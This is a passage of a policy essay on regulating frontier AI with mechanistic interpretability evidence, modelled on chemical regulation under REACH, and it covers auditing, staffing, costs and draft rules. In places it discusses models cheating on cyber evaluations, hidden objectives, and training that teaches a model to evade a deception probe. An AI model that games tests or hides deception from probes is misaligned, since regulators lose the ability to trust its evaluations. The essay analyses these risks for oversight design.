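Toxicologists could compare the new skin-allergy tests with the mouse test because both followed written guidelines. The OECD's guideline for a 90-day study in rats, for example, calls for at least ten males and ten females at each of three doses, plus a control group. REACH also requires laboratories to run new toxicity tests under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of international rules on records, equipment and inspections, so a regulator in Helsinki can rely on a study from a laboratory in Osaka.

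Interpretability has only general advice, such as Lan and colleagues' list of common mistakes and ways to catch them. A patching result may depend on the choice of prompts, so researchers should try several sets and report how much the results vary. A sparse autoencoder's "deception" feature may stay inactive during some deceptive answers, so researchers should measure how many the feature misses. They should also run their method on a network with random weights, because if it finds a deception circuit there too, finding one in the trained model means little.

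An auditor could apply this advice today, but "several sets of prompts" could mean three or three hundred, and a developer in a hurry would use the smaller number. Lan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. If so, two honest laboratories could file different explanations of the same model, and an auditor would have no obvious way to choose between them.

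Biologists dealt with part of this problem through MIAME, a minimum list of what researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. The list lets others interpret and repeat the experiment, but it doesn't prescribe what result is good enough. An AI regulator could adopt a similar reporting standard long before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the UK's accreditation service could certify testing firms. Certification would help a regulator identify competent firms, but a competent firm can still use a method that doesn't work.

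REACH also specifies which properties a company must test. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* proposes eight requirements for AI, covering everything from defining a property to correcting a fault. Experts in the field where people will use the model define the safety property, and technical auditors find the relevant circuits and validate them. The auditors must then give an explanation that those experts can understand and estimate how much it covers. After a correction, somebody checks that it lasts and has no side effects.

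According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically locate circuits in large models, and they can't translate findings faithfully into the experts' terms while measuring how much of the model's behavior those findings explain. Suppose auditors find a circuit that accounts for 60% of a credit model's refusals. A bank's regulator would want to know whether race plays a part in the other 40%. Auditors looking for a hidden objective would need nearly complete coverage, because the objective could be in whatever part they had not explained.

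### A product that changes and reacts to the test

A solvent's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but a developer can change a model's weights, standing instructions or tools in an afternoon. Any of these changes could make earlier evidence out of date.

In one respect, a model is easier to identify than a chemical. German reviewers found that more than a quarter of key studies in REACH dossiers had tested a material other than the registered one. An inspector can calculate a hash of a model's weights, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the developer gives access to the computers that serve customers, the inspector can use the hash to confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use.

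But a hash changes completely after any change to the model, whether a trivial correction or a month of retraining, so the law has to specify which changes require new evidence. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the government would evaluate the most capable models before release. The blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for retesting later versions but doesn't supply them. A workable rule might require new evidence after any further training that affects a listed property, and whenever the developer gives a model new tools or more freedom to act on its own.

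A model can also react to a test, which no chemical can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Seth and Sankarapu write that regulators know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what those products can do. Nobody has a similar description of how a frontier model can fail.

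AI testers have some advantages over toxicologists. They can copy a model, run the same test a thousand times and change one internal component between runs. They also test the product itself, while a toxicologist has to extrapolate from rats to people. A regulator who doubts a developer's result could repeat the test in days, whereas repeating a long animal study would take months and kill more animals. The main extrapolation in AI comes earlier, when researchers validate a method on planted faults and then use it to look for natural ones.

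### Few developers and few inspectors

ECHA took 17 years to check less than a quarter of its tens of thousands of dossiers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision review of OpenAI's blueprint, puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at roughly five. If each released four major versions a year, a regulator would receive about 20 submissions annually and could check them all.

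This would make a large difference to enforcement. Under REACH, a company that skips a test has a good chance of going uncaught for years, so only a large fine would deter it. If a regulator is certain to check every submission and can recognise a bad one, skipping the test saves almost nothing. The European Union can also fine AI companies heavily. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the maximum for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

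The number of submissions could grow. Khan expects more model versions and more internal deployments. Other developers are also not far behind the leaders. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Each company is also harder to punish because there are few of them. Millions of people would notice if a regulator withdrew a leading model, far more than would notice if ECHA stopped the sale of one solvent.

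At present no testing body has both the staff and the legal powers for this work.

| Body | Staff or money | Power to obtain a model |
|---|---|---|
| US centre in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Voluntary cooperation |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary cooperation |
| EU AI Office | 71 people in the two main units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | Compulsory since August 2026 |

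The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want its findings to be independent.

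American companies also can't read the standard the government applies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. There may be good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, but a company can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check that standard for mistakes.

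Britain has more experience. By December 2025 its institute had evaluated over 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked American companies in September to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access. The institute is also cautious about what testing can achieve. It describes current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,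 calls for global action* (2026).

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Cybersecurity was a particular strength, but that expertise, though useful, doesn't qualify staff to judge a patching experiment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

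### How a developer could comply on paper

Developers who wrote their own claims would probably choose easy ones. REACH prevents chemical companies from doing this by fixing the list of endpoints, and an AI regulator could similarly publish a list of claims. A list limited to claims that a verifier can decide today would leave out hidden objectives. To include them, the regulator would have to accept "we looked and can't be sure" as an answer.

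A developer could also define the model narrowly. It might submit evidence on a chatbot and then sell an agent that uses the same weights with a browser and a payment account. It might describe a new model as an update, or use it only inside the company, where a rule about public release would not apply. Some chemical companies similarly avoided most of the tests by claiming that a substance was an intermediate. The best rule would probably define the product as the weights together with the tools and permissions that users will get, and count internal use as deployment.

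A developer could also use read-across, by submitting results from last year's model and arguing that this year's is similar. The EU's Code of Practice already accepts this argument as a reason to do without outside evaluators. This saves work when little has changed, but models with a common origin can differ in the property that matters. The 56 models in AuditBench all started from the same Llama model and had different faults. A developer that relies on an older model should at least have to run a few of the same tests on the new one.

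Redactions could hide much of what remains. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan thinks these categories could cover almost anything. She suggests that companies file a complete version confidentially and that someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. Some secrecy would be justified because Seth and Sankarapu warn that the techniques that identify the components behind a model's refusals could also help an attacker disable those components.

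Training a model to satisfy a probe has no close counterpart in chemistry. A company can send the laboratory a purer sample, but it can't train the chemical to pass the test. If training rewards a model for a low score on a deception probe, the model may become more honest, or it may just learn to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The score improves in both cases, so the regulator can't use it to determine which happened.

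This could happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a probe wrongly passes 10% of models that have a hidden objective, and a developer trains 20 versions of such a model. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

A developer that released its best-scoring version would therefore probably pass. The true figure might be lower because the versions would share much of their training, but a regulator that saw only the winning score could not tell how many attempts the developer had made.

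Seth and Sankarapu try to make this harder by requiring three kinds of internal evidence, since a model that had adapted to one would not automatically satisfy the others. The three protect less if they all rely on the same mistaken idea of where the property is, just as the three laboratory tests for skin allergy often missed the same chemicals. A regulator could also keep some of its own probes secret, never let developers train against them, and require a log of every version a developer tested. But secret probes gradually become less useful if developers receive a score after each attempt, and the log depends on the developer's honesty unless inspectors can compare it with computing records.

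All of these safeguards need an evaluator who is willing to report unfavourable results. Under several American proposals, developers would hire and pay private evaluators, and Sexton warns that these evaluators could become rubber stamps. Rotating evaluators or assigning them at random would help if there were many, but Khan finds that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI. She argues that because there are so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could build a private industry. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money.

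Government testers may have conflicts of interest too. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so an agency's staff may be regulating a former employer or hoping to return to it. A White House could also press the agency to favour one company over another. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund they don't control, would remove the direct financial pressure on private evaluators, but not the political pressure on an agency.

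### What a requirement might cost

The best published cost estimates are for the regulator. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the Commerce Department's centre needed $26 million a year for a limited programme and $84 million for all the tasks in the government's AI Action Plan. It put the centre's funding at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger centre with its own high-security computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. None of these estimates is specifically for checking mechanistic evidence.

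They do allow a rough calculation. Suppose ten specialists need three months to review one submission, which is 2.5 years of work. At the Institute for Progress's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical post, their time would cost $875,000. The institute also allows 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing:

$875,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = about $1.14 million

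To review 20 submissions a year, the regulator would need 50 specialists and about $23 million. That is more than twice the American centre's current allocation, but only 27% of the $84 million. If each review took twice the work, the cost would still be only about $45 million. Hiring 50 suitable people would probably be harder than getting the money.

Computing accounts for $77,000 of each review. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, that would buy about 1,070 days of use, compared with the single day that Seth and Sankarapu's protocol allows. That would cover many probes and patching experiments, but some methods, such as natural language autoencoders, cost far more. It would make sense for the developer to build such a tool once and let the verifier use it, although the verifier would then need to check the tool.

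Suppose a developer assigns 20 researchers to each submission for three months, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. That comes to $5 million per model, or $20 million a year for four models. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one at California's threshold of $500 million would spend 4%. REACH placed a similar burden on companies with small sales, though those companies were much smaller. An AI law could reduce the burden by requiring less evidence from a company in its first year above the threshold, unless early tests showed a dangerous capability.

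Delay would probably cost more than the evidence. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government may ask for up to 30 days' access to a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. For a developer that replaces its best model every six months, 30 days is a sixth of the time between models. If the new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, a month's wait would postpone that much revenue, nearly 90 times what the regulator would spend on the review. The wait would cost less if competitors had to wait as long, or if verifiers began work before training finished.

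Regulators also need a rule for reviews that run late. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. The American chemicals law of 1976 did much the same, and the reform that ended this automatic permission led to a long backlog. Khan proposes a middle course, a limited extension when the regulator misses the deadline. The regulator should have to publish its reasons for the extension, or extensions could become routine.

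### Three draft rules

The experience with chemicals gives a fairly good idea of how an AI law could fail. Suppose legislators are considering three drafts:

- *Disclosure rule.* Before deployment, a developer must publish the results of every test it has run on the model's internals, or declare that it has run none.
- *Evidence rule.* Before deployment, a developer must submit evidence on each claim in the regulator's list, including evidence from the model's internals, in a form that an independent verifier can reproduce. An inconclusive result is acceptable if the developer reports it honestly.
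- *Certificate rule.* Nobody may deploy a frontier model until an accredited tester certifies that it has reached the minimum score on every listed internal test.

| Failure seen in chemicals | Disclosure rule | Evidence rule | Certificate rule | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies avoid finding hazards | Developers run no internal tests | Developers use weak methods | Developers run only the listed tests | A minimum set of tests, plus access for outsiders |
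| Complete files contain poor evidence | Developers publish summaries that nobody can check | Weak arguments fill every entry | Models reach the score without being safer | A verifier repeats key results with its own prompts |
| The evidence concerns another material | Results come from an older version | Developers borrow results without good reason | The certified model differs from the one on sale | Hashes, and a list of changes that require new tests |
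| Companies don't update their files | Reports go out of date | Claims no longer fit the model | Old certificates stay in force | Expiry dates and a new check after major changes |
| The regulator has too few staff | Nobody reads the reports | Bad submissions go unnoticed | Releases wait, or go ahead unchecked | A levy on developers and limited extensions |
| The rules preserve old methods | Little risk | Some risk, if the list names methods | Developers optimise for an outdated score | Yearly review of the list, with no methods named in the statute |

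The disclosure rule would cost little and could start at once, but it repeats the worst feature of the old American chemicals law, which let a company remain ignorant of its chemicals' hazards. Compulsory access to models would change this, because outsiders could run the tests a developer had avoided. Without access, the rule would mostly collect information from companies that already run such tests.

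The evidence rule is closest to REACH and would probably reproduce many of its faults in the first year. Most look repairable, because a verifier could read all 20 submissions and repeat the main results. The rule would also show which claims developers can't support, something no current law does. Its main weakness is that a developer could submit a thorough, honest and inconclusive account of hidden objectives and then deploy the model anyway. A legislator who considers that risk intolerable will find the rule too weak, however well the regulator enforces it.

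Only the certificate rule would stop a model because of such uncertainty, but nobody knows what share of naturally arising hidden objectives any test catches. Better drafting can't supply that measurement, and without it any minimum score would be close to a guess. Expiry dates, secret probes and generous funding would make the testing more honest but wouldn't make a pass more informative. A certificate could still become reasonable for a narrower claim, as it did for skin allergy once scientists understood the mechanism and had known cases to check the tests against.

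Under either of the first two drafts, the regulator would need the power to suspend a product when a later check finds the evidence inadequate, a power ECHA lacks. It should be able to suspend a model because evidence is missing or irreproducible, without first proving that the model is dangerous. Suspending a frontier model need not leave customers without a product, because the developer could often keep them on the previous version while it repaired the submission. Buyers of a withdrawn solvent may not have that option.
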